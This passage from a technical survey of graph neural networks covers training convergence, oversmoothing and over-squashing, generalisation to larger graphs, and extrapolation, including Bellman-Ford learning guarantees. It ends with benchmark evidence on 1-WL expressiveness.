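The ring example shows when this argument works. The table gives how fast the loss falls in a message-passing network, relative to a network without message passing that has the same errors. The message-passing network receives only the second feature, and all its weights equal 1.

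| Layers | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 5.51 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 8.14 |

Without skip connections, the number of terms grows with depth, but every term contains the shrunken feature, and on the ring the total falls. Whether depth alone speeds up training therefore depends on the graph. On Cora, averaging removes some differences much more slowly. *Backward Oversmoothing* (Keriven, 2025) gives a factor of 0.971 per layer for the most persistent ones, compared with 2/3 on the ring. For those differences, the same calculation gives a speed of 2.7 for two layers and 4.9 for six, with a peak at about 16 layers. This fits the experiments of Xu and colleagues on networks with two, four and six layers, in which the deeper ones trained faster with or without skip connections.

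These skip connections also let a network bypass its deeper layers, so its lowest possible training loss is guaranteed to be no higher than a shallower network's, a guarantee that plain deep networks lack.

Labels also affect training speed. Random labels correlate weakly with the aggregated features, which makes the gradients smaller, and training with them was much slower on Cora and Citeseer. Maskey and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect on molecules.

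### Starting weights that guarantee convergence

The theorem does not specify how to choose starting weights that keep $\lambda$ above zero. Xu and colleagues gave a sufficient condition, but it is hard to check for particular weights. Patel, Savostianov and Schaub (2025) describe an explicit choice in *Convergence of gradient based training for linear Graph Neural Networks*. The first matrix is zero, the middle ones have ones on the diagonal, and the last has the number $a$ on its diagonal. If $a$ is large enough and no layer is wider than the one before it, gradient flow converges exponentially, and so does gradient descent with small enough steps.

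The required $a^2$ is proportional to $4^H/\sigma^2$, so each extra layer quadruples it even if $\sigma$ stays the same. In this version, $\sigma$ is the smallest nonzero singular value, so a duplicated feature, which can make the smallest singular value zero, no longer invalidates the guarantee.

With $d$ features and at least as many labelled nodes, each layer multiplies $\sigma$ by roughly $\mu$, the $d$-th largest eigenvalue of $S$. If $\mu=0.5$, each extra layer cuts the guaranteed convergence rate to a quarter. If $S$ sums over neighbours instead of averaging them, $\mu$ can exceed 1 and $\sigma$ can grow with depth. But the gradients also grow, so gradient descent needs smaller steps. Faster convergence in the theorem's units of time therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer steps, and neither do GIN's larger constants.

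On synthetic graphs with 30 features, Patel and colleagues found that $\sigma$ was smallest when about 30 nodes had labels. Training is therefore slow at the point where least squares also has high estimation error.

They also trained a two-layer linear network on a graph of 3,107 US counties, with edges between counties that share a border. The network predicted monthly air temperatures from surface temperature, rainfall, sunlight and air pollution, using labels for three quarters of the counties. The loss fell faster for aggregation matrices with a larger $\sigma$ and for larger $a$, as the theorem predicts.

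A further theorem was meant to guarantee convergence to the solution with the smallest total squared weights. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions on the starting weights cannot be met, so it is still unclear how to start training to ensure both convergence and small weights.

### Oversmoothing in the forward pass

Averaging also makes the nodes' vectors more alike, and with enough layers they can become nearly identical. Keriven shows that the distance between the vectors in layer $k$ and a state where they are all equal is at most $C(\lambda s)^k$. Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which one round of averaging eventually shrinks the most persistent differences (2/3 on the ring), and $s$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a vector. If $\lambda s$ is below 1, the differences shrink exponentially with depth. Larger weights can counteract the averaging,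 so a deep network could in principle learn not to oversmooth.

This bound holds for linear networks. For nonlinear ones, the proof requires every round of averaging to shrink all differences, but on Cora one round can enlarge some differences by a factor of 4.48. In Keriven's experiments, the vectors still converged exponentially on all six graphs, at about the rate the linear theory predicts.

Oversmoothing is the usual explanation for the poor performance of deep graph networks. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tested this explanation by comparing a GCN with networks designed to prevent oversmoothing. PairNorm rescales the node vectors to keep the total distance between them stable. GCNII adds the initial features back at every layer and mixes the identity matrix into the weights. The table shows test accuracy on Cora in per cent.

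| Layers | GCN | GCN with PairNorm | GCNII |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.1 | 69.6 | 76.3 |
| 4 | 74.3 | 63.9 | 75.3 |
| 8 | 36.0 | 60.4 | 75.7 |
| 16 | 31.9 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| 64 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 76.3 |

The GCN's collapse at eight layers is more likely due to training failing to find good weights than to averaging alone, although test accuracy alone cannot confirm this. Averaging multiplies the most persistent differences between nodes on Cora by 0.971 per layer, so they keep 79% of their size after eight layers. The GCN uses a slightly different average, but enough information probably remains to do much better than 36% accuracy.

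GCNII does not collapse as it gets deeper, but the extra layers help little. On Citeseer, 62 more layers raised its accuracy only from 76.0% to 77.6%, and on a graph of words from an article about the Roman Empire, its accuracy peaked at four layers. Kormann and colleagues conclude that most of the relevant information is close to each node. Skip connections can therefore make a deep network trainable without making it more accurate than a shallow one.

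### Oversmoothing in the backward pass

If larger weights could prevent oversmoothing, why does training not find them? Keriven's answer is that the error signals become smooth too. To compute gradients, training starts from the errors at the output and passes them back through the layers. If $E_k$ holds the error signal at every node in layer $k$, then

$$E_k=\rho'(Z_k)\odot\big(P^\top E_{k+1}W_{k+1}^\top\big).$$

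Here $P$ is the averaging matrix, $Z_k$ holds the layer's values before the activation function $\rho$, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Each step multiplies the errors by $P^\top$, which mixes them between neighbours just as $P$ mixes the features.

Suppose three consecutive nodes of the six-node ring have the label 1 and the other three have −1, and that oversmoothing has made all the outputs equal. The best the last layer can do is output 0 everywhere, which leaves an error of size 1 at every node, positive at three and negative at three. These errors mix and cancel as they pass back through the layers. After eight rounds of averaging, the largest is about 0.05, so the earlier layers receive almost no signal even though every prediction is wrong.

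For a network with $H$ layers, Keriven proves that the distance of $E_k$ from a completely smooth signal is at most

$$C(\lambda s)^{H-k}+C'\lambda^k.$$

Here, a signal is completely smooth if it is proportional to the long-run weights of the averaging. For a plain average over neighbours, these weights are the nodes' degrees. The first term is small far from the output, and the second is small far from the input because the node vectors there are already alike, which makes the factors $\rho'(Z_k)$ nearly the same at every node. The error signals are smoothest in the middle layers, where both terms are small.

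The main theorem is that, in a deep enough network, the gradients of all the layers are close to zero once the last layer has almost stopped changing. This happens because the smooth error signal is proportional to the average error over all the nodes. When the outputs are nearly equal, training the last layer makes this average vanish, even if the individual errors are large.

The theorem assumes that forward oversmoothing occurs, that the graph is connected and that repeated averaging converges exponentially. The activation function's derivative must change gradually, which excludes ReLU. The weights may stretch vectors only slightly, and the input to the last layer must not vanish. For regression with labels that average zero, Keriven also constructs regions of weight space where all gradients are nearly zero but the loss is about as high as if the network always predicted zero.

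This differs from the usual problem of vanishing gradients, because the gradients can be large until the last layer has adapted. It is also specific to graphs. Keriven gives a counterexample for plain feedforward networks of any depth, in which the last layer has a zero gradient but an earlier layer does not. A near-zero gradient does not prove that training is stuck permanently, because the point may be a saddle that gradient descent leaves slowly. The theorem also does not show that the last layer always adapts before the others.

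The depth needed for gradients to fall below $\delta$ depends strongly on the graph. If the weights do not stretch vectors, it is roughly $2\ln(1/\delta)/\ln(1/\lambda)$, ignoring constants. For $\delta=0.01$, this gives about 31 layers on a dense synthetic graph, 106 on WikiCS (a graph of linked Wikipedia articles) and 313 on Cora. The theorem therefore does not explain the collapse at eight layers on Cora either.

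Graph networks also trained worse than feedforward networks in Keriven's experiments. The networks had 100 layers, or 40 on the dense graph, and were trained to predict class labels treated as numbers. On the synthetic graphs and WikiCS, the graph networks' gradients quickly became tiny while their training loss was still high, whereas feedforward networks of the same depth kept improving. The effect was less clear on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Every node was labelled, so the training loss measures optimisation error directly.

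Skip connections that add each layer's input to its output largely prevented both kinds of oversmoothing. But the signal can then grow like $(1+s)^H$ over $H$ layers. With 100 layers, this factor is about 130 for $s=0.05$ and 14,000 for $s=0.1$, so the starting weights have to be small. Even with a suitable $s$, the loss tended to level off at a higher value than it did for the feedforward networks.

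### Vanishing gradients and distant nodes

The collapse at eight layers more likely happens because gradients shrink in most directions long before the most persistent differences disappear. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear GCN layer with random starting weights. Compared with a plain layer, this layer multiplies the average squared size of a gradient by $\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the averaging matrix, between −1 and 1. For $\lambda_i=0.5$, ten layers shrink the gradient to about a thousandth of its size.

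Arroyo and colleagues attribute oversmoothing to the same shrinking, which drives all node vectors towards zero. Keriven notes that vectors can also become identical without shrinking, so this is only one way in which oversmoothing occurs. Their remedy keeps a copy of the previous vectors:

$$H_{k+1}=\Lambda H_k+B\,F(H_k),$$

where $H_k$ now holds the node vectors in layer $k$, $F$ is an ordinary message-passing layer, and $\Lambda$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. If the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ are close to 1, gradients pass through many layers almost unchanged. With this design, accuracy on Cora did not deteriorate with depth.

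Long distances cause a related problem. If every node of a tree has three neighbours, 1,536 nodes lie exactly ten steps from any given node, and their information has to fit into one vector of fixed length. This is over-squashing, which Alon and Yahav described in 2020. Later work measures it by how much a node's final vector changes when the initial features of a distant node change. Arroyo and colleagues quote the bound

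$$\Big\|\frac{\partial h_v^{(k)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\Big\|\le(c\,w\,d)^k\,(O^k)_{vu}.$$

The first factor depends on the model, through the steepness $c$ of the activation function, the largest weight $w$ and the vector length $d$. The second depends on the graph, through the matrix $O$ that combines each node with its neighbours. If each node of the tree averages its own vector with those of its three neighbours, then with five layers the graph factor for two nodes five steps apart is $4^{-5}=1/1{,}024$. This is also the probability that a message gets from one of these nodes to the other in Kemper and colleagues' lossy version of 1-WL.

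Rewiring the graph, for example by adding edges between distant nodes, increases the second factor. Arroyo and colleagues argue that one must also increase the first. They tested this on peptides by removing the parts of their network one after another. The table adds these parts in turn from top to bottom. It gives average precision for predicting a peptide's functions (higher is better) and the error in predicting its structural properties (lower is better).

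| Network | Functions | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 60.9 | 33.4 |
| With messages from more distant nodes | 57.8 | 26.0 |
| Also keeping the previous vectors | 61.4 | 25.8 |
| Also with eigenvalues close to 1 | 72.1 | 27.0 |

For the functions, distant messages helped only when combined with eigenvalues close to 1. For the structure, distant messages provided nearly all the improvement, and eigenvalues close to 1 made the result slightly worse. Arroyo and colleagues present both parts as necessary, but only the results for the functions support this. The table also does not show whether the gains come from fitting the training data better or from a smaller generalisation gap.

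Rewiring alone has had mixed results. Kormann and colleagues tested three rewiring methods on seven node-level and four graph-level tasks, and none helped consistently. With the best depth for each network, rewiring raised GIN's accuracy on PROTEINS from 66.5% to 72.9%, but on ENZYMES the best rewired network reached 58.4%, compared with 60.6% without rewiring. On the peptide functions, all three methods lowered the best result, which agrees with the second row of the table. Kormann and colleagues suggest that most tasks do not need information from distant nodes. Their evidence comes from common benchmarks, so it does not rule out over-squashing on tasks that do need such information.

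### Training set networks

Deep Sets processes each element separately before adding up the results, so its first stage cannot oversmooth. Its difficulty comes from the sum, which passes the same error signal back to every element. The gradient for the weights of $\phi$ adds up the contributions of all the elements, so with similar elements and the same error signal, a set of 1,000 produces a gradient about 100 times as large as a set of 10. A learning rate that suits small sets may then be too high for large ones. Mean pooling removes this difference by dividing each contribution by the number of elements.

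Stacks of equivariant layers can oversmooth, because a set behaves like a graph in which every pair of elements is joined. If each layer moves every element halfway to the mean of the set, the differences between elements shrink by a factor of 1,024 in ten layers. A skip connection, which adds each layer's input to its output, prevents this. The differences then grow by half in each layer, but they may become too large in a deep network.

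Normalisation controls the size of the vectors but can remove information. A common method subtracts the mean of each element's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both $(1,3)$ and $(2,6)$ into $(-1,1)$, so later layers cannot tell the two elements apart. Using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole set keeps them distinct, although it still removes the set's overall scale. Keeping such elements distinct may be one reason a normalisation layer designed for sets improved Deep Sets in the experiments that Kimura and colleagues report.

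### Expressive power and training loss

A more expressive network may have a lower minimum loss, but it does not always reach a lower loss in practice, as Abboud and colleagues' failure to train the matrix-multiplication network shows. In 2021, Xu and colleagues described whether more expressive networks reach a lower loss as an open theoretical question.

Moustafa, Kummer and colleagues (2025), in *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks*, studied how the loss changes with the weights. They recorded the weights after every epoch, found the two directions that best reproduce the path of training, and plotted the loss on the plane they span. For a GCN on Cora, the surface was flat and noisy without skip connections and smoother with them. The plot shows only two of the many directions in which the weights can move, so even where the surface looks flat, the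 loss may decrease in another direction.

Moustafa and colleagues also measured the loss at different depths. It stayed between 0.85 and 0.88 for two to five layers and rose to 1.33 for six, while accuracy fell from 81.5% with three layers to 77.9% with six. More rounds of message passing allow finer distinctions between nodes, so these results do not suggest that expressive power lowers the loss. But they do not settle the question, because Moustafa and colleagues do not say whether the loss is for training or test nodes, and because a deep GCN without skip connections may be unable to represent everything a shallower one can.

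Changing only the training method had a much larger effect. When Moustafa and colleagues switched partway through training to steps that use the local curvature of the loss, the final loss of a GCN on Cora was 0.03 instead of 0.31. Both runs used the same architecture, so expressive power cannot explain the difference.

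## Generalising to larger graphs and sets than those trained on

A graph or set network accepts inputs of any size, so one can train it on small graphs, where labels are easy to obtain, and apply it to large ones. Most generalisation bounds do not cover this case because they assume that training and test graphs come from the same distribution. Nerem and colleagues note in their work on random features that a network must first be able to represent the target at every size. This condition is not sufficient, because several functions may fit the small graphs equally well but differ on larger ones.

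Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the task of counting edges. Suppose every node has the feature 1 and a single linear layer with a sum readout makes the prediction. For a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, its output is

$$n(w_1+b)+2mw_2,$$

where $w_1$ multiplies a node's own feature, $w_2$ multiplies the sum of its neighbours' features and $b$ is a constant. The correct solution is $w_1+b=0$ and $w_2=1/2$. But a ring has as many edges as nodes, so on rings every solution of $w_1+b+2w_2=1$ has zero error, including one that counts nodes instead of edges. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the solution nearest its random starting weights, which is almost certainly not the correct one. Training on rings of many sizes does not help. Adding one path of four nodes does, because it has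 only three edges and only the correct solution fits both.

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that simple regularisation does not solve the problem, but whether it does depends on the penalty. On rings, the solution with the smallest squared weights is $w_1=b=1/6$ and $w_2=1/3$. It predicts 3,333 edges for a complete graph on 100 nodes, which has 4,950. Penalising the absolute values of the weights instead selects the correct solution whenever nodes have more than one neighbour on average.

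### Local structures missing from small graphs

A node's vector after $d$ layers depends only on its 1-WL colour after $d$ rounds. Yehudai and colleagues prove that two more layers let a network assign any values to any finite set of these colours.

Suppose a $d$-layer network can solve a task, and every test graph contains a node whose colour never occurs in training. Then some network with at most $d+3$ layers solves the task perfectly on the training graphs but has arbitrarily large error on every test graph. The construction gives each node's vector an extra coordinate, which is 0 for colours from the training graphs and 1 for new ones. The readout sums this coordinate over all nodes, and the last layer multiplies the total by a large number. For example, if no node in training has more than four neighbours, such a network can count edges perfectly on the training graphs and be wrong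 by a million on any graph that has a node with five neighbours.

Any sufficiently flexible class contains functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, so the theorem does not show that training finds these weights. It does show that the networks can fit the training data and still fail elsewhere because of new local structure, rather than because of the number of nodes itself.

Experiments with random graphs support this. Yehudai and colleagues labelled the graphs with the output of a randomly chosen network, so a perfect solution existed for every size. They trained a wider network on graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, and its error on new graphs of these sizes was close to zero. With the same edge probability, the error rose steadily as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. When they lowered the probability to keep the average degree constant, the network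 had a much lower error on large graphs. On 100-node graphs, the error was lowest at an edge probability of 0.15, which gives about the same degrees as in training.

Deeper networks generalised worse to larger graphs, which fits the theory because more rounds produce more colours. They may also have done worse because their sums over neighbours grow with a higher power of the degree, which increases the squared error.

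The evidence from real data is less clear. Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven data sets and tested on the largest tenth. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out small graphs and on large graphs. The distance between the colour distributions of small and large graphs is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no colours.

| Data set | Distance | Small graphs | Large graphs |
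|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social network) | 1 | 56.5 | 41.1 |
| Twitch (social network) | 1 | 69.7 | 60.5 |
| IMDB (film collaborations) | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
| PROTEINS | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| NCI1 (compounds) | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 |
| NCI109 (compounds) | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 |

Accuracy fell about as much on the two sets of compounds, where most colours are shared, as on the three social data sets, where the colours hardly overlap. On Deezer it dropped below the 50% expected from guessing, so the relation between structure and label may change with size, and a learner cannot infer that change from small graphs.

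Unlabelled large graphs can help a network generalise to larger graphs. Yehudai and colleagues first trained the network on both small and large graphs to predict how many nodes with each feature occur at each depth of the tree that describes a node's colour. This raised average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

The readout can cause errors on larger graphs even when they contain no new colours. Every node in a ring of 600 has the same colour as every node in a ring of six, but the sum over the nodes is 100 times as large, so the feedforward network that follows the readout has to extrapolate.

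Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that ReLU networks do this in a very limited way. Let $f$ be a two-layer ReLU network, and move away from the origin in a direction $v$. Then for any step $h>0$,

$$f(tv+hv)-f(tv)\to\beta_v h\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within $\epsilon$ of this limit once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output must become linear eventually, but the theorem also gives the speed. It assumes an infinitely wide network and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training range.

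Such networks therefore cannot extrapolate a quadratic function or a cosine. They can extrapolate a linear function, but only if the training data cover enough directions. In one dimension, a ReLU network without constant terms has one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so training on positive numbers alone leaves the second slope undetermined. Xu and colleagues proved that in $d$ dimensions, training on $d$ perpendicular vectors and their negatives is enough. With random examples, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution covers every direction.

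### Shortest paths with sums and minimums

A network with min aggregation can imitate the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths with simpler modules:

$$h_u^{(k)}=\min_{v\in N(u)}\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)},h_v^{(k-1)},w_{vu}\big).$$

The MLP only has to learn the sum $h_v+w_{vu}$, which is linear, so it can extrapolate to longer distances and larger edge weights. The minimum is part of the architecture and works for any number of neighbours.

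With sum aggregation, the MLPs also have to compute the minimum. A single sum network can approximate it for any number of neighbours if all distances lie between, say, 0 and 10. For each of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, the network counts the neighbours with a distance below the threshold and caps the count at 1. The number of thresholds with a count of 1 then determines the minimum to within about 0.1. Sum networks are therefore expressive enough within this range, but training on small graphs does not guarantee that they learn this solution. Above 10 there are no thresholds, and the output follows straight lines.

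Xu and colleagues tested both designs on larger graphs and on unfamiliar graph structures and edge weights. The min network extrapolated much better, although the difference was smaller within the training range. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that a network extrapolates well if its modules only need to learn linear functions. This condition is stricter than algorithmic alignment, which only requires each step to be easy to learn. The nonlinear steps can also go into the input features. For predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, they gave each edge the mass and distance terms from Newton's law. These terms added no information but improved extrapolation.

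How well a network extrapolates still depends on its training graphs. Xu and colleagues proved that a one-layer network with max readout learns the correct function for finding a graph's largest degree if the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees and in how many nodes have them. Rings do not satisfy this condition, and networks trained on them extrapolated worse. Complete graphs do not satisfy it either, because their largest and smallest degrees are equal, but networks trained on them extrapolated well, so the condition is not necessary. For shortest paths, networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs made larger errors.

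### Training graphs that force the right algorithm

Xu and colleagues did not prove their hypothesis for shortest paths. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a min network must have learned $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford. The input marks the source with 0 and every other node with a very large number.

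Their simplest example is a one-layer network with five parameters. When both of its ReLU functions are active, its output is

$$w_2\min_{u\in N(v)}\big(W_{11}x_u+W_{12}w_{uv}+b_1\big)+b_2.$$

This is a Bellman-Ford step exactly when $w_2W_{11}=w_2W_{12}=1$ and $w_2b_1+b_2=0$. Eight paths of one or two edges are enough to enforce these conditions. If every output on them is within $\epsilon/20$ of the correct value, the network's error on any graph is at most $\epsilon$ times the correct distance plus $\epsilon$.

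Larger networks have more ways to fit a few paths, so the main theorem adds a penalty of $\eta$ for every nonzero parameter. With $L$ message-passing layers and feedforward modules of $m$ layers each, $mL+mK+K$ nonzero parameters are enough for $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford. Two steps with two message-passing layers and two-layer modules need ten nonzero parameters. The training graphs are chosen so that the errors of a network with fewer than ten increase the loss by more than the smaller penalty reduces it. An eleventh nonzero parameter adds $\eta$ to the loss. A network whose loss is within $\epsilon<\eta$ of the minimum therefore has exactly ten nonzero parameters, arranged as in Bellman-Ford, and a set of weighted paths in the training data forces their values to be nearly right.

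The resulting guarantee holds for graphs of any size. If the training set contains $M$ nodes that are reachable from their sources, every $K$-step distance $x$ satisfies

$$(1-M\epsilon)\,x\le h\le(1+M\epsilon)\,x,$$

where $h$ is the network's output. For an accuracy of 1% with $M=100$, the loss must be within 0.0001 of its minimum.

A graph may be arbitrarily large, but the guarantee covers only paths of up to $K$ edges. Applying a two-step network 50 times would reach 100 edges, but an error that could be 1% per application could compound to 64%.

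Gradient descent cannot minimise the penalty directly, because the number of nonzero parameters changes in jumps. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the parameters' absolute values instead, and the trained networks extrapolated well. A network can predict well before the whole algorithm is in place. *MINAR* (2026) presents a method for finding the part of a trained network that carries out an algorithm. In a two-layer min network, the parameters of the Bellman-Ford part generalised later than the full model.

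### Which other algorithms have guarantees

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extend such guarantees to many algorithms. They assume a pseudometric under which finitely many balls of any given radius cover all inputs of every size. The target and the networks must be Lipschitz. For any desired accuracy, some network must approximate the target that closely while keeping its computed Lipschitz bound within the same fixed limit. The training set contains one example $x_i$ from each ball, and the loss penalises networks whose bounds exceed the limit.

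For a new input $x$ in the same ball as $x_i$, the error of the network $f$ on the target $f^*$ is at most

$$|f(x)-f(x_i)|+|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|.$$

If both Lipschitz constants are 5, the radius is 0.01 and the error on $x_i$ is 0.02, the total error is at most 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12. This bound holds for every input, not just on average over a distribution, but it requires the training error to be small on every example. With 1,000 examples, the average error must be below 0.00002 to guarantee that none exceeds 0.02.

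Wittig and colleagues prove that networks with mean, max or min aggregation, or with suitably normalised sums, meet the covering and Lipschitz conditions. The guarantee covers PageRank, which scores a node by the scores of its neighbours, as well as Bellman-Ford. With the common damping factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the PageRank scores within 0.01 of their final values on a graph of any size, though a network with 29 layers may be hard to train. The guarantee also covers the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit, because it is equivalent to a shortest-path problem. The number of items must be bounded, since each item needs a layer, but the weight limit can be arbitrarily large.

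If degrees are unbounded, the theorem does not cover ordinary sums, and the VC dimension is infinite. A network with sums can compute degrees, and complete graphs of different sizes have degrees that differ by at least 1. Under any pseudometric that makes the degree Lipschitz, these graphs are therefore at least a fixed distance apart, so finitely many small balls cannot cover them. Such tasks can still be learnable. For example, the linear edge counter uses ordinary sums, and one ring and one path determine it.

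Message passing fails on other tasks because it cannot represent them. One example is computing the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. In a complete graph on six nodes where the edges of a six-node ring have weight 1 and all others have weight 10, the total is 5. If the edges of weight 1 form two triangles instead, the total is 2 + 2 + 10 = 14. Message passing gives the same output for both graphs because every node in each has two edges of weight 1 and three of weight 10.

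Marking the source node removes this obstacle for shortest paths. On random graphs with 64 nodes, Wittig and colleagues measured a test error of 0.97 without the mark and 0.003 with it.

They also reduce the training set for $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford to $K+1$ paths. They replace the count of nonzero parameters with a weighted sum of absolute values, which gradient descent can minimise. If the loss is within $\epsilon<1/2$ of its minimum, the error on every $K$-step distance $x$ is at most $\epsilon(x+1)$. The network must have exactly $K$ layers and pass a single number along each edge. The training edge weights and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with $K$, so the method is impractical for large $K$.

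The table gives the test error with this penalty and with two standard ones, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted absolute values | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Absolute values | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| Squares | 0.0336 | 0.0343 | 0.0369 |

The error did not grow with the size of the graph for either penalty on absolute values. With a penalty on squares, the error was about ten times as large as with the weighted penalty, but it varied so much between runs that one bad run may explain most of the difference. The networks computed only two or three steps, so the experiment does not test long paths.

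Neither group proves that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss. For most algorithms other than Bellman-Ford, the general theorem of Wittig and colleagues also does not specify which training graphs to use, and finding a suitable cover may require a lot of computation.

### When outputs carry over from small inputs to large ones

Many tasks have no known algorithm to imitate. In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead start by choosing which small and large inputs should count as equivalent. For example, a set can be treated as equivalent to the same set padded with zeros, or to the set with every element duplicated equally often. The table shows how these operations change the pooled value of the set $\{-3,-1\}$.

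| Pooling | Original | Padded with two zeros | Every element duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Mean | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Maximum | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Padding a set with zeros does not change the output of sum pooling, provided that $\phi(0)=0$, and duplicating every element does not change the output of mean or max pooling. The right choice depends on whether the target is a total, which should not change when zeros are added, or a property of the distribution that produced the elements, which should not change when every element is duplicated.

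The network must also be continuous with respect to a distance that treats equivalent inputs as identical. If it is Lipschitz and inputs of size $n$ approach a limit at a rate $R(n)$, then its outputs for sizes $n$ and $m$ differ by at most a constant times $R(n)+R(m)$. In a test with untrained networks on samples from a normal distribution, the output converged at the expected rate of $1/\sqrt n$ with mean pooling but kept changing with sum and max pooling, because both the sum and the largest sample grow with the number of samples.

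Levin and colleagues derive a bound for training on $N$ inputs of size $n$ and testing on the limit of ever larger ones. In simplified form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}\le C\big(s_N+W_1(\mu,\mu_n)\big)+B\sqrt{2s_N^2\ln2+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the Lipschitz constants of the network and the loss, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $s_N$ shrinks as $N$ grows, more slowly if covering the data takes more balls. $W_1(\mu,\mu_n)$ is the earth mover's distance between the limiting distribution $\mu$ and the distribution $\mu_n$ of inputs of size $n$. Adding training examples does not reduce this distance, so it cannot fully replace using larger ones.

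Two experiments on sets agree with the theory. Mean pooling worked best for estimating a statistic of the distribution a sample was drawn from, and max pooling worked best for finding the largest distance of any point from the origin. In both cases, the best network was the one continuous with respect to the same distance between sets as the target function.

For graphs, Levin and colleagues use duplication, which replaces each node with several copies. This suits dense graphs but not sparse ones. The norms they use are related to the share of possible edges a graph contains. This share is only 0.002 for a ring of 1,000 nodes, so large rings and large collections of triangles are all close to the empty graph. A network that is Lipschitz in the cut norm, which is never larger than this share, must therefore give them nearly the same output.

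Transfer between sizes also does not guarantee a low error, since a network that gives the same output for every input transfers perfectly. Levin and colleagues tested networks on a weighted count of the triangles at each node in dense random graphs. Message passing is provably transferable on this task, but it did poorly on large graphs because it cannot count triangles. A more expressive network that operates on the whole adjacency matrix, with its layers restricted to keep it continuous, did best.

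Adding expressive power without such a restriction can make transfer worse. For predictions about nodes after training on one large graph, *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* adds a transferability error to the usual approximation and estimation errors. The transferability error is twice the largest difference, over all functions in the class, between the expected error at the training size and its limit as graphs grow. Enlarging the class can therefore increase the transferability error but never reduce it, even when the larger class has a lower approximation error.

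## What benchmarks show about more expressive graph networks

Papers that introduce a network more powerful than 1-WL usually report better predictions on standard data sets. The ability to separate more graphs can explain this improvement only if the data contain graphs with different labels that 1-WL cannot distinguish, and the most widely used data sets contain almost none.

### The highest accuracy that 1-WL allows

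Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, examined 11 collections of molecules, proteins and social networks, grouped the graphs in each that 1-WL fails to separate, and gave every group its most common label. The resulting accuracy is the highest that a message-passing network without extra features can reach on that collection. The table shows this accuracy, in per cent, for five of the collections. With no rounds of message passing, a network can use only the number of nodes of each type in a graph.

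| Data set | Distinct graphs identified, 1 round | Distinct graphs identified, 3 rounds | Highest accuracy, no rounds | Highest accuracy, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 100 | 100 | 81.3 | 100 |
| PROTEINS | 100 | 100 | 91.9 | 99.7 |
| NCI1 | 94.2 | 100 | 91.3 | 99.8 |
| MUTAG | 32.3 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 100 |
| IMDB-M | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 63.3 |

Three rounds of 1-WL distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs in every data set except MUTAG, a set of 188 compounds, where the graphs that remain indistinguishable do not lower the accuracy limit. A more expressive invariant network therefore has the same accuracy limit as three-layer message passing on all 11 data sets.

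Accuracy on IMDB-M, a dataset of film collaborations, has a low upper limit because some identical graphs have different labels, and no invariant network can classify them all correctly. About 81% of the graphs have an identical copy elsewhere in the dataset. These copies also make IMDB-M a poor test of generalisation, because a network can memorise a graph in training and then be tested on its copy.

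Zopf concludes that when more expressive networks do better on these data, something other than their expressiveness must be the cause. The argument is convincing about how well networks can separate graphs, but a lookup table would reach the same limits, so we cannot tell from those limits which architecture will predict well.

One possible cause is that some networks are easier to fit. Zopf trained one-layer networks on NCI109, a set of compounds for which one round of 1-WL allows 99.7% accuracy. GIN fitted 88.1% of the labels and a GCN 76.9%, while a feedforward network given the 1-WL colour counts fitted 99.7%. The GCN cannot separate everything that 1-WL can, so part of its shortfall may be approximation error. GIN can match 1-WL if it is wide enough, so its shortfall must come from limited width or optimisation error.

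### Networks that ignore the edges

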